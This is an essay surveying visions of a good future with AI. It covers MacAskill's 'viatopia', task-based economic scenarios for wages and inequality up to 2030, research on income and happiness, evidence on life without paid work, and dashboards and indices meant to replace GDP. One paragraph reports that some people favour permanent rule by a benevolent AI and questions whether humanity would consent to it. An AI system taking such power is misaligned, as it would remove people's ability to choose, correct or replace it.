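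People with power might also use the argument to justify taking more. If the best future is a tiny target and other people will never agree on it, someone who feels sure of their values has a reason to seize control. Forethought answers that this would achieve little. A person with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth, and could do more good by working on shared problems in case people do come to agree. This answer is convincing when applied to most people, but much less so when applied to a president or the head of a leading AI company, who might be able to multiply their power enormously.

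MacAskill argues against committing to any particular ideal, because some utopian movements of the twentieth century did terrible harm and because we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He wants society to aim instead for "viatopia", a condition from which it could find its own way to a near-best future. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with many different moral views could thrive, many futures would still be possible, and people would make the big decisions thoughtfully.

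Viatopia is hard to object to, but some people building AI appear to want a different kind of good outcome. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting people in San Francisco, including an employee of a large AI company, who regard permanent rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. These are one newcomer's impressions after three weeks in the city, so they can't show how common the view is. People could be very comfortable under such an AI, but its rule would still close off the choices that viatopia is meant to keep open.

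### Modest utopias

In *Protopia*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) argues for abandoning utopia as a goal, because a world without problems would be boring and would stop progressing, and because one person's utopia would become another's prison. He prefers "protopia", a future that improves in small steps and always has new problems to solve. This protects people from grand plans, but a series of small improvements can still lead to a bad outcome, as it could if one insurer after another replaced its claims handlers with AI.

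*Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) takes a position between these two. Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough. If AGI is going to transform society, he argues, people have to decide which transformations they want, and they need some vision of a good future to do so. After considering the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope. The essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. According to the platform, its essays do not represent Google's official view.

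Cave wants AGI to help establish the conditions for flourishing, which is close to Sen's approach because a society can provide schooling, security and free time without deciding what people should do with them. Humility also gives people a reason to keep revising their vision as they learn from it. Cave's utopianism resembles viatopia in this respect, though it puts more weight on describing what people hope for. That could matter politically, since far more voters might campaign for a shorter working week or an end to dementia than for keeping options open.

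A modest utopia could still miss most of what MacAskill thinks is possible, but a society that can revise its plans can become more ambitious later. Revision works less well for decisions that are hard to undo, such as who may claim other star systems or whether digital minds can vote. It also depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and the citizens of *Brave New World* would vote to keep soma, the drug that makes them content.

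## How AI may divide income, and what the division does to wellbeing

AI changes both how much an economy can produce and what people's work is worth. Keynes left open the question of who would receive the income, and that question is therefore harder to avoid.

### A model built from tasks

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. In the model, AI either helps a worker do a task faster or does the task by itself. When AI does a task by itself, the pay for that task goes to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on.

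Suppose a company pays a lawyer $100 to review a contract, and an AI system can do it for $90. The company saves only $10, but the lawyer loses $100. If the AI can do it for $20, the lawyer still loses $100, but the company and its customers have $80 more to spend on other things, including work that only people can do. Workers as a whole can therefore do better with very cheap, capable AI than with AI that is barely good enough to replace them.

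The model's main equation for wages combines these effects:

rise in the average wage ≈ m × d × a − ⅔ × (rise in the price of renting capital)

Here m is the share of the economy's work that AI can affect, d is the share of that work for which people use it, and a is the productivity gain when they do. All the rises are in logarithms, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The last term reflects AI's need for data centres and other equipment. If investors can't build these fast enough, the owners of existing equipment can charge more, leaving less for wages. The fraction is two thirds because capital starts with 40 per cent of income and labour with 60.

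In the middle of the paper's three scenarios, m is 0.30, d is 0.40 and a is 0.45, so wages would rise by about 5 per cent if capital were plentiful. But the price of renting capital rises by 4.6 per cent, so wages rise by only about 2 per cent.

In the model, AI affects only what the paper calls cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. These employ 62 per cent of American workers. People who lose such jobs have to look for work elsewhere, which takes time because a software engineer can't immediately become an electrician.

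### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with an economy that has no AI and grows by 2 per cent a year.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, against no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, against no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
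| Wages in other jobs, against no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The average wage is 9.7 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but fewer people have jobs, so workers' total income barely changes. They get 45 per cent of the economy's income instead of 60 per cent, but the economy is 32 per cent larger. Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher.

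Pay also shifts among workers, with total pay in cognitive occupations 31 per cent lower than without AI and total pay in other occupations higher by nearly the same amount of money. According to the paper, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would compensate cognitive workers for their losses and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent better off. No society has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

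Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current data can't rule any of them out. The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI, and the median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario.

Some of the model's omissions could change these results a great deal. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Electricians do so well in the extreme scenario because no machine can do the wiring. The model also leaves out politics and the further job losses that occur when unemployed people spend less. Owners with 81 per cent more income could use some of it to lobby for lower taxes, while voters could demand a larger share, and either would change how much of the gain workers keep.

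### Whether wages catch up

In the extreme scenario, wages depend heavily on how easily investors can add capital. In the main version, a 1 per cent rise in the price of renting capital leads investors to supply 3 per cent more of it. The average wage is 9.2 per cent lower than without AI if they supply only 1 per cent more, and 30.1 per cent higher if they supply as much as anyone wants at an unchanged price.

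In standard theory, the long run looks like the last of these cases, because people can always build more machines. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) sets out the reasoning. Suppose an economy produces 100 and its machines cost 40 to own, which leaves 60 for wages. A new technology then raises output to 130 with the same machines. If the machines' owners try to keep the extra 30, other investors can build more machines and offer workers higher wages. This continues until machines earn only the usual return, and in this simple case wages rise to 90.

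Caselli and Manning prove that new technology raises the average wage under these conditions:

- Doubling every input doubles output.
- Markets are competitive.
- The interest rate does not rise.
- Machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

Some kinds of workers can still lose, and they may be the majority. If robots need a rare metal, doubling every input may be impossible, and the metal's owners, rather than workers, could take the gains. Wages can also fall if AI weakens competition and companies raise their prices. The proof compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it does not show how many years workers would have to wait.

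Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect much greater inequality in the long run. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than other people and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because tools such as hammers need people to use them. As hammers accumulate, each one earns less, and the people who can use them earn more. Robots that work without people would remove this limit on inequality, and capital owners' share of income could then approach 100 per cent.

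The two views make different assumptions about whether production will keep needing people. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. Extra capital raises labour's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. In a common model where labour starts with 60 per cent of income, doubling the capital per worker raises that share to 75 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is 2, the share falls to 51 per cent after one doubling and below 5 per cent after ten.

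Most evidence so far puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour in the United States. But the machines in those studies needed operators. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, wages outside the office rise because physical work still requires people. If robots could do that work too, nothing in the model would hold wages up in the same way.

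However, workers' share of income can fall without wages falling. If total wages grow by 1 per cent a year and capital income by 10 per cent, after fifty years workers are 64 per cent better off, but their share of income has dropped from 60 per cent to 2 per cent. Caselli and Manning's view of workers' pay and Trammell and Patel's view of inequality would then both be right.

Inequality in such a world would depend on who owns the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for income in the United States, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Many poorer Americans have most of their savings in a house, which would earn little from automation. If all income came from capital, the coefficient for income might settle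 at around 0.95, compared with the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63. It would keep rising if some families went on saving more or earning higher returns than others, unless war, a reckless heir or strong redistribution interrupted them.

Poor countries could suffer most. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this equipment would no longer help them catch up if nobody needed the workers. Trammell and Patel doubt that oil and minerals would make up for the loss, because natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

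Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may well raise capital's share of income, but not that the share will reach 100 per cent. That would happen if people no longer had a comparative advantage over machines in anything. Otherwise, capital would have to grow faster than labour income forever. Investors would have to keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile however many robots already existed, and a shortage of land or energy could prevent that. Fast progress also makes existing AI obsolete, so investors need higher returns to cover their losses. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead level off at 60 or 70 per cent.

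This is a good reply to the claim that inequality would grow without limit. It is less reassuring about the next few decades, because a capital share of 70 per cent would already be far above the 55 per cent in the extreme scenario. Daron Acemoglu describes a less drastic possibility. In it, wages grow in the long run, but a higher saving rate leads firms to automate more, which first lowers wages and then slows their growth.

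### Income and life satisfaction

If extra income did nothing for people who already had enough, it would hardly matter for wellbeing which of them received AI's gains. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole had not become happier as their country grew richer. This puzzle seemed to support the idea that extra income stops helping once people have enough. Perhaps people get used to a higher income, or mainly want to have more than their neighbours, which growth can't give to everyone.

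Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, summarizes the reply she and Justin Wolfers developed using better data. Life satisfaction rises with income at a similar rate within and between countries. Across countries, the correlation between average life satisfaction and the logarithm of GDP per person is about 0.8. They found no income at which the benefit stops, and the relationship is no weaker among richer countries. In most countries, life satisfaction also rises as the economy grows. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which followed 33 European countries over time, likewise found that everyday emotions tended to improve as GDP rose.

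Easterlin's paradox no longer looks like a general rule, but a rich country can still grow for decades without becoming happier, as the United States has. Since the early 1990s, fewer Americans have said they are very happy and more have said they are not too happy, although average income has grown. Stevenson suggests this is partly because the gains went disproportionately to people at the top, and she also points to loneliness. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020.

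Stevenson and Wolfers found that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so equal percentage gains in income add equal amounts of wellbeing. If wellbeing is b × ln(income) plus a constant, doubling someone's income always adds b × ln 2, or about 0.69b, whether they start with $20,000 or $200,000. An extra $1,000 adds about ten times as much wellbeing for the person with $20,000, because it is a ten times larger percentage of their income.

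Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that day-to-day happiness rises with income without levelling off. Many people had believed for years that it does level off, and in 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported, from more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, that happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Killingsworth used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, and collected 1.7 million answers. The slope of happiness against log income was 0.109 below $80,000 and 0.110 above it. Life satisfaction also rose steadily, and its correlation with log income was stronger, at 0.17 compared with 0.09 for happiness.

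Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the smartphone data separately for happier and unhappier people. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the study's 100-point scale, a doubling of income went with about 1.3 extra points below $100,000 and 0.2 above it. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21, and among the happiest 30 per cent happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below.

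Happiness did plateau as income rose, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. Gallup asked whether people had felt emotions such as happiness or sadness for much of the previous day. Most people already gave the best possible answers, so the questions could detect a fall in misery but not a rise in happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may relieve many of the troubles of poverty but not heartbreak or clinical depression.

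These differences are all small. Median happiness at an income of $250,000 was about five points higher than at $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

### The same output, divided three ways

A simple example shows how much the division of income could matter. In a hypothetical town of 100 people with a total income of $10 million a year, ninety workers live entirely on wages and share $6 million, while ten owners live entirely on capital and share $4 million. The split into two classes is only an illustration, but the changes in output and shares come from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, rounded to 32 and 45 per cent.

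If each person's wellbeing is the logarithm of their income, AI has these effects:

| | Each worker's income | Each owner's income | Rise in average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $66,667 | $400,000 | |
| Extreme scenario | $66,000 | $726,000 | 0.05 |
| Extra output shared in proportion to income | $88,000 | $528,000 | 0.28 |
| Extra output shared equally per head | $98,667 | $432,000 | 0.36 |

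In the extreme scenario, wages total $5.94 million instead of $6 million, so the workers gain nothing (with unrounded figures, they gain half a per cent). The owners' wellbeing rises by ln(726/400), or 0.60, but they are only a tenth of the town, so average wellbeing rises by 0.05. If everyone's income rose by 32 per cent instead, the average would rise by ln(1.32), or 0.28. An equal payment of $32,000 to each person would raise it even more, because the payment equals 48 per cent of a worker's income but only 8 per cent of an owner's.

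GDP is identical in the last three rows, yet average wellbeing rises about seven times as much when everyone receives an equal payment as when the owners keep the gains. Average wellbeing can even fall as GDP grows. In the extreme scenario, if capital expands slowly, GDP is still 21 per cent higher than without AI, but the labour share falls to 41 per cent. The town's workers would lose about 17 per cent of their income, and average wellbeing would fall by 0.11 even though the owners' incomes rose by 78 per cent.

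In real societies, many workers own shares through a pension and many owners also work, so some of the gains would reach people who live mostly on wages. But the example assumes all workers fare the same, while in the extreme scenario many of them lose their jobs. With a logarithm, a large loss lowers wellbeing more than an equal gain raises it. Someone with no income would have infinitely low wellbeing, which is a reason not to take the formula literally at very low incomes. The example also leaves out what owners spend on replacing old equipment and what people get from a job besides money. Taxes or public funds could move a town from one row to another, though taxing capital might also reduce the amount of capital.

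### How far the logarithm can be trusted

These figures rest on the assumption that income causes wellbeing, but most of the evidence shows only a correlation. Happiness may raise income, and good health may improve both. Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, cites a randomised trial of a guaranteed income as evidence that giving people more money doesn't necessarily improve their wellbeing in the long run. She also points out that American women became less satisfied during decades when their incomes rose, perhaps because society began to expect them to succeed in both career and family.

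The conditions attached to income may matter as well as the amount. In the smartphone study, Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives could account for 74 per cent of the association between income and day-to-day happiness. The finding is correlational, and everyone in the study had a job. But if people value income largely because it gives them control, a payment that the government or a company could withdraw at any time might improve their wellbeing less than the same amount in wages.

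An unequal division could be worse for wellbeing than the logarithm implies if people compare their incomes with those of others. *Income and Well-Being* reports that higher absolute income and higher relative income both reduce negative emotion, but only higher relative income increases positive emotion. If so, the town's workers would be less happy in the extreme scenario, where their pay hardly changes but the owners' incomes nearly double. Giving everyone 32 per cent more would also help less, since nobody would move ahead of anyone else. The similar slopes within and between countries are evidence against a very strong effect, because comparison with neighbours should make the slope much steeper within countries.

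No one knows whether the curve holds at incomes that no society has reached. *Money and Happiness* (2024), also by Killingsworth, compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two samples of wealthy people (49 and 2,129) and found the wealthy substantially happier. But these people were rich in a society where most others were not, so part of what they enjoyed may have been things a whole population can't have at once, such as other people's services or a house on the best beach. The straight line between life satisfaction and log income must also eventually flatten, because the satisfaction scale stops at 10 and log income has no maximum. At the extreme scenario's growth rate, incomes would double about every five years, and a society could reach that point within a few decades.

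## Wellbeing when paid work is no longer needed

Many people doubt that a society where hardly anyone has a paid job could be happy, even if AI's income reached everyone. In a recent US poll, 67 per cent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Spencer's *Envisioning the Future of Work* describes a disagreement among scholars. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want technology to keep people in work, because they think work gives meaning to life. "Post-work" writers think most jobs under capitalism are meaningless and want machines to take them over sooner.

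*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Google DeepMind, reviews studies of people who already live without an ordinary job or could afford to: the unemployed, lottery winners, retired people, citizens of the Gulf states and spouses who depend on a partner's income. The researchers left out trials of guaranteed incomes because the participants generally work or need to. They chose the studies by their own judgement rather than a fixed procedure, and a few of the studies support weaker conclusions than the review draws from them.

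A job gives people money, a structure for the day, contact with others and status. The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose benefits such as a timetable, a shared purpose and status. David Fryer replied that they suffer mainly because they are short of money and can't plan their lives. An Australian study cited by Chan and colleagues suggests that both were partly right. Financial strain best predicted how unemployed people felt. Status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact did not.

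### Losing a job

*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) pooled 29 studies that followed people over time in developed economies. Unemployed people scored 0.32 standard deviations lower on wellbeing than employed people, which would put the average unemployed person at about the 37th percentile of those in work. For people who had been unemployed for more than a year or two, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations, or 0.53 without two estimates that used a different statistical method.

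Part of this gap exists because unhappy people are more likely to become or stay unemployed. Gedikli and colleagues found that low wellbeing predicted later unemployment more strongly than the reverse. Studies of firm closures avoid this problem, because a firm that shuts down dismisses all its workers, whatever their wellbeing. According to Chan and colleagues, Danes who lost their jobs in this way had a 79 per cent higher risk of death that year and an 11 per cent higher risk even 20 years later. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the number of extra deaths is small. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

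Unemployed people rate their lives as a whole much lower than employed people do, but their average daily mood is about the same. They feel sadder while doing the same things, but they spend more of the day on things they enjoy. A hedonist would therefore worry less about unemployment than someone who measures wellbeing by life satisfaction.

Much of the damage may be reversible. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, another meta-analysis, estimates that finding a new job reduces symptoms by about 0.27 standard deviations, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as low. This recovery depends on finding a new job, which would be harder if AI had taken over the person's whole occupation.

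### Leaving work by choice

Most retired people are satisfied with their lives even though they don't have jobs. *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being* (Bonsang and Klein, 2011) followed 4,018 West German men aged 50 to 70 and compared each man's life satisfaction before and after he retired. Voluntary retirement had no significant effect, while involuntary retirement lowered life satisfaction by 0.56 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

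| Change in satisfaction with | Voluntary retirement | Involuntary retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | −0.42 | −1.29 |
| Free time | +1.17 | +0.80 |
| Health | +0.15 | −0.25 |

Bonsang and Klein also estimated how much each of these matters for life satisfaction. By their estimates, the fall in satisfaction with income accounts for about 0.21 of the 0.56-point loss in life satisfaction, and the gain in free time offsets part of that. Income, free time and health together leave about two thirds of the loss unexplained.

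Bonsang and Klein's study did not ask men why they had stopped working, so the remainder cannot be confidently attributed to a lack of choice. It counted a man as a voluntary retiree only if he said he would "definitely" not go back to work, which means a man who left happily and later grew bored could count as involuntary. Other evidence does suggest that choice matters. Chan and colleagues cite a study of mothers in which those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

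Retirement has downsides that satisfaction surveys miss. Comparisons of countries with different pension rules suggest that early retirement causes a significant drop in cognitive ability. Retired people also report slightly less purpose on average, although purpose often rises among those who leave physically demanding jobs with little freedom.

### Retiring from unemployment

People who go straight from unemployment into retirement have no job before or after, so any change in how they feel can't come from gaining or losing one. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed 696 long-term unemployed Germans through this change. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47, while that of people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that unemployed people suffer because society expects adults of working age to have a job,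 and that they feel better once this expectation no longer applies to them.

Chan and colleagues write that these people's incomes hardly changed, but in the 2011 version of the study their incomes rose by about 6 per cent. Hetschko and colleagues still find a gain in wellbeing when they hold income, health and job search constant, but mainly for men. Among people with no earlier long spell of unemployment, the gain was 0.41 points for men and 0.03 for women.

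*Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), a larger study by the economist Coen van de Kraats and three colleagues, used differences in the age at which ten European countries let people draw a pension. After unemployed men reached the early retirement age, their rate of depression fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The drop was 18 points in the first year and 37 points five years later, by which time more men of their age had retired, according to USC Dornsife. Unemployed women showed no such improvement. If the expectation to work is responsible, it seems to have affected mostly men in these generations, whom society expected to be breadwinners.

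Relief from stigma is the most natural explanation, but an unemployed man who moves onto a pension at 62 may also feel more secure. Officials can cut off unemployment benefit if someone refuses a job, whereas a pension normally continues for life.

### People who could stop working

Most lottery winners keep working, even though many could afford to stop. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, between 85 and 89 per cent did so. The average prize in the Swedish study was a little under $400,000, which would not support most people for life. But the average in one of the American studies was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours.

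This shows that people want something from work besides the wage, though it doesn't show that they would be unhappy without it. Someone who quits at 40 still has friends who mostly work during the week. The winners' choices also support a middle course between the two camps Spencer describes. Spencer wants technology to shorten working hours and improve the work that remains, which is close to what the winners used their money to get.

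The Gulf states are an example of governments providing jobs for their citizens. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied than private employees. But public jobs there have also paid better, been more secure and demanded less work, so the comparison can't show that a guaranteed job is good in itself.

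Better evidence comes from the United States. The Civilian Conservation Corps gave young men outdoor work during the Great Depression, and taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a comparable programme in the 1990s, had similar results. However, both programmes prepared young people for work at a time when employers still needed them, so some of the benefit might disappear if no ordinary jobs followed.

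### Two kinds of transition

Chan and colleagues attribute the differences between these groups to three factors: whether people choose to stop working, whether they can get work's other benefits elsewhere, and what their society expects and provides. These factors have different implications for sudden lay-offs in some occupations than for an abundance in which few people need to work.

| | Sudden, uneven job losses | General abundance |
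|---|---|---|
| Choice | Few people chose to leave, so many fare like workers whose firm has closed. | People who are glad to stop fare like voluntary retirees. Those who still want a job and can't get one do worse. |
| Other sources of work's benefits | People have had no time to find any, and many are short of money. | Clubs, volunteering and public projects have time to grow. |
| Norms and safety nets | Most neighbours still work, so the stigma remains. Good benefits soften the blow. | The stigma may fade, but nearly everyone relies on the payments. |

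The first column is more reliable because it describes something close to ordinary unemployment. It would fit the previous section's extreme scenario for 2030 well, in which nearly a fifth of office and professional workers are unemployed while electricians prosper. Safety nets matter. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which depression rose almost four times as much after plant closures in the United States as in Europe, where benefits are more generous, though culture may explain part of the difference.

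The evidence on norms is weaker than the review makes it look. Chan and colleagues cite Gedikli and colleagues for the finding that unemployment hurts more in countries where people feel a stronger duty to work. But the pooled gap was nearly the same in those countries (0.22 standard deviations) as in the others (0.20). It grew to 1.25 in the first group only when Gedikli and colleagues dropped one very large study, and a separate test of the correlation was not significant. The studies of people retiring from unemployment are better evidence that norms matter.

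Older people seem to benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week, with little extra benefit beyond two. Lorenti, De Rose and Racioppi (2024), in *Volunteering during early retirement reduces depression*, also found a benefit. People who are already healthy and happy are more likely to volunteer, so simple comparisons will exaggerate the effect. But if even part of the effect is real, replacing the non-financial benefits of a job would not require forty hours of substitute work a week for everyone.

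### Whether norms would adapt

All five groups live in societies where most working-age adults have jobs or look for them. Retired people are admired for having done their share, and younger workers produce what they consume. The data include no close counterpart to a 25-year-old whose work has never been needed and whose friends are in the same position. That person might be much worse off than a retired teacher, or might not miss work at all.

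Optimists expect the stigma to fade once life without a job is normal, and some evidence supports them. In Britain, the gap in wellbeing between unemployed people and people with jobs is smaller where unemployment is high, and researchers have found the same in Germany, Australia and South Africa. The gap is also smaller for unemployed people whose partner is unemployed. Another study used regional votes in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits to measure how strongly people believed that people should work, and found a smaller gap where that belief was weaker.

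But the wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people can also narrow because employed people become less happy. Chan and colleagues report that this sometimes happens when unemployment rises, perhaps because workers fear that they will lose their jobs next. High unemployment also changes who is unemployed, since lay-offs reach healthier and more confident people. And job loss raises the risk of death more where local unemployment is high. The regional studies support the idea that norms adapt, but they describe places where many people are looking for work, which are very different from places where few people want it.

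History suggests that adaptation can be slow. Stevenson describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of the work of American housewives. At first, people expected cleaner houses, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that their effort no longer had a point, which Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". Over the following decades, millions of women found a new role in paid work, a solution that would not be available if AI did the paid work too.

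People also find meaning outside paid work. In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose, and the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for religion. In Japan, people's sense of having something to live for is more closely related to volunteering and community life than to income. Stevenson concludes that societies should give more recognition to roles such as parent, neighbour and mentor. These roles could survive automation, though parents might lose part of theirs if their children prefer to ask an AI for advice.

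### Depending on whoever pays

Even if norms adapt, people without wages still depend on someone else for their income. A wife who depends on her husband's income may be content with this until she wants to leave him. Among unhappily married women, those with jobs are more likely to leave, while happily married women are no more likely to leave if they work. When couples divorce after 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent, partly because many women gave up years of paid work to raise children.

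The same can happen to a whole population. After oil prices crashed in 2014, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to objections with more repression. Earlier surveys that found public employees contented did not predict this, because they measured how people felt about the arrangement while it lasted.

People who depend on the state can still have power over it, as pensioners do when they vote to protect their pensions. But if everyone lived on a public income, people could not strike or move to another employer, as workers can. Even if they were free to spend every day as they liked, they might have no choice about whom to depend on.

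## Proposals to measure progress by wellbeing

GDP leaves out most unpaid care, free time, health, the condition of the natural world and how people feel about their lives. An hour of volunteering adds nothing to it, and neither did the relief that long-term unemployed Germans felt when they retired. With AI, GDP can also move in the opposite direction from wellbeing. When a lonely person pays for more hours with an AI companion, GDP rises even if the loneliness gets worse. When a free AI translator replaces a paid one, GDP may fall even though more people can read what they want.

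Suppose an AI service helps each of 10,000 people produce and earn an extra £500 in a year. Its constant prompts make half of them feel harried, which lowers their life satisfaction that year by 0.1 points, leaving aside any effect of the extra money. GDP rises by £5 million but does not reflect the fall in satisfaction. That fall is small compared with the effect of unemployment. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) cites an estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction in Britain by 0.46 points, on top of the effect of the lost pay.

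There are three main designs for a better measure. A dashboard shows separate indicators side by side. A composite index weights the indicators and combines them into one number. A single currency converts every effect into one unit, such as consumption or life satisfaction, so that people can compare effects directly with costs.

### A dashboard of 31 indicators

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP chose a dashboard, which has four components:

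- Foundational principles (5 indicators), such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions.
- Current wellbeing (14), from disposable income and healthy life expectancy to life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day.
- Equity and inclusion (6), such as the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth and women's hourly pay relative to men's.
- Sustainability and resilience (6), which covers the produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital that a country passes on.

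The last component corrects a well-known fault in GDP, which rises in the year a country cuts down its forests and sells the timber, even though the country's natural capital shrinks. Many governments already collect close to half of the indicators, because these come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Several indicators would show harm from AI. If AI took over entry-level jobs, for example, the share of young people outside work, education and training would rise. But the dashboard has no indicator for whether people can vote out their government. Its two measures of institutions are satisfaction with public services and confidence in the civil service, and a benevolent autocracy could score very well on both. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts that its indicators give only a partial view of human rights, and wants institutional safeguards alongside them.

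If the 10,000 users of the AI service were a whole country, the dashboard would show that income had risen by £500 per person and that, leaving aside the effect of the money, average life satisfaction had fallen by 0.05. It would not show whether the country was better off. The group acknowledges this limitation and recommends developing a few headline indices, but its members could not agree on one. One option was to adjust household income for inequality. Another was to also reduce the result when a country falls short of a benchmark in areas such as health or air quality.

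Giving no overall verdict may be more honest, because ministers then have to argue openly about what matters most. But 31 numbers may be too many for people to take in, and people the group consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. GDP also comes out every quarter, while several of the dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has run into the same problem with its own dashboard of 60 measures. The ONS says that since May 2026 it has updated the full set only once a year, and seven headline measures, including life satisfaction, every quarter.

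### Weights and thresholds

Anyone who combines many indicators into one number has to decide how much each one counts. The UN's Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income. That is easy to explain, but the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls such weights "essentially arbitrary". Statisticians can instead derive weights from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgements without removing them. Experts or participants in public meetings can choose the weights, though the result then depends on who takes part and on the wording of the question. Researchers can also estimate weights from people's choices, or from how strongly each indicator correlates with life satisfaction.

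GDP has weights too. It values goods at market prices, so a person who spends ten times as much as a neighbour has ten times the influence on the total.

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index sets a threshold for having enough of each thing. It has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains, including health, time use, culture, governance and living standards. The calculation has three steps:

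1. For each indicator, a survey establishes whether a person has enough. Six years of schooling is enough, for instance, and a seventh adds nothing.
2. A person counts as happy if they have enough on at least 66 per cent of the indicators by weight.
3. The index equals 1 minus the share of people who are not yet happy multiplied by the average share of indicators on which those people fall short.

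In 2010, 59.1 per cent of Bhutanese were not yet happy, and on average they fell short on 43.4 per cent of the indicators. The index was therefore 1 − 0.591 × 0.434, or about 0.74.

The thresholds prevent some gains from offsetting losses. For example, extra income for someone already rich cannot make up for a lack of sleep. But under the 66 per cent rule, a person could fall short on every indicator of health, time use and living standards, three of the nine domains, and still count as happy.

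Most small changes would not affect the index. The £500 from the AI service would count only for people it lifted over the income threshold, and the 0.1-point fall only for people it pushed below a satisfaction threshold. The index could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many people were near each threshold.

Bhutan also shows why it matters who chooses the indicators, since an index can express either a people's own idea of a good life or the majority's idea of how everyone should live. One of Bhutan's indicators concerns Driglam Namzha, the national code of dress and conduct. The government enforced this code on the Nepali-speaking minority in the late 1980s, shortly before tens of thousands of them fled or were expelled.

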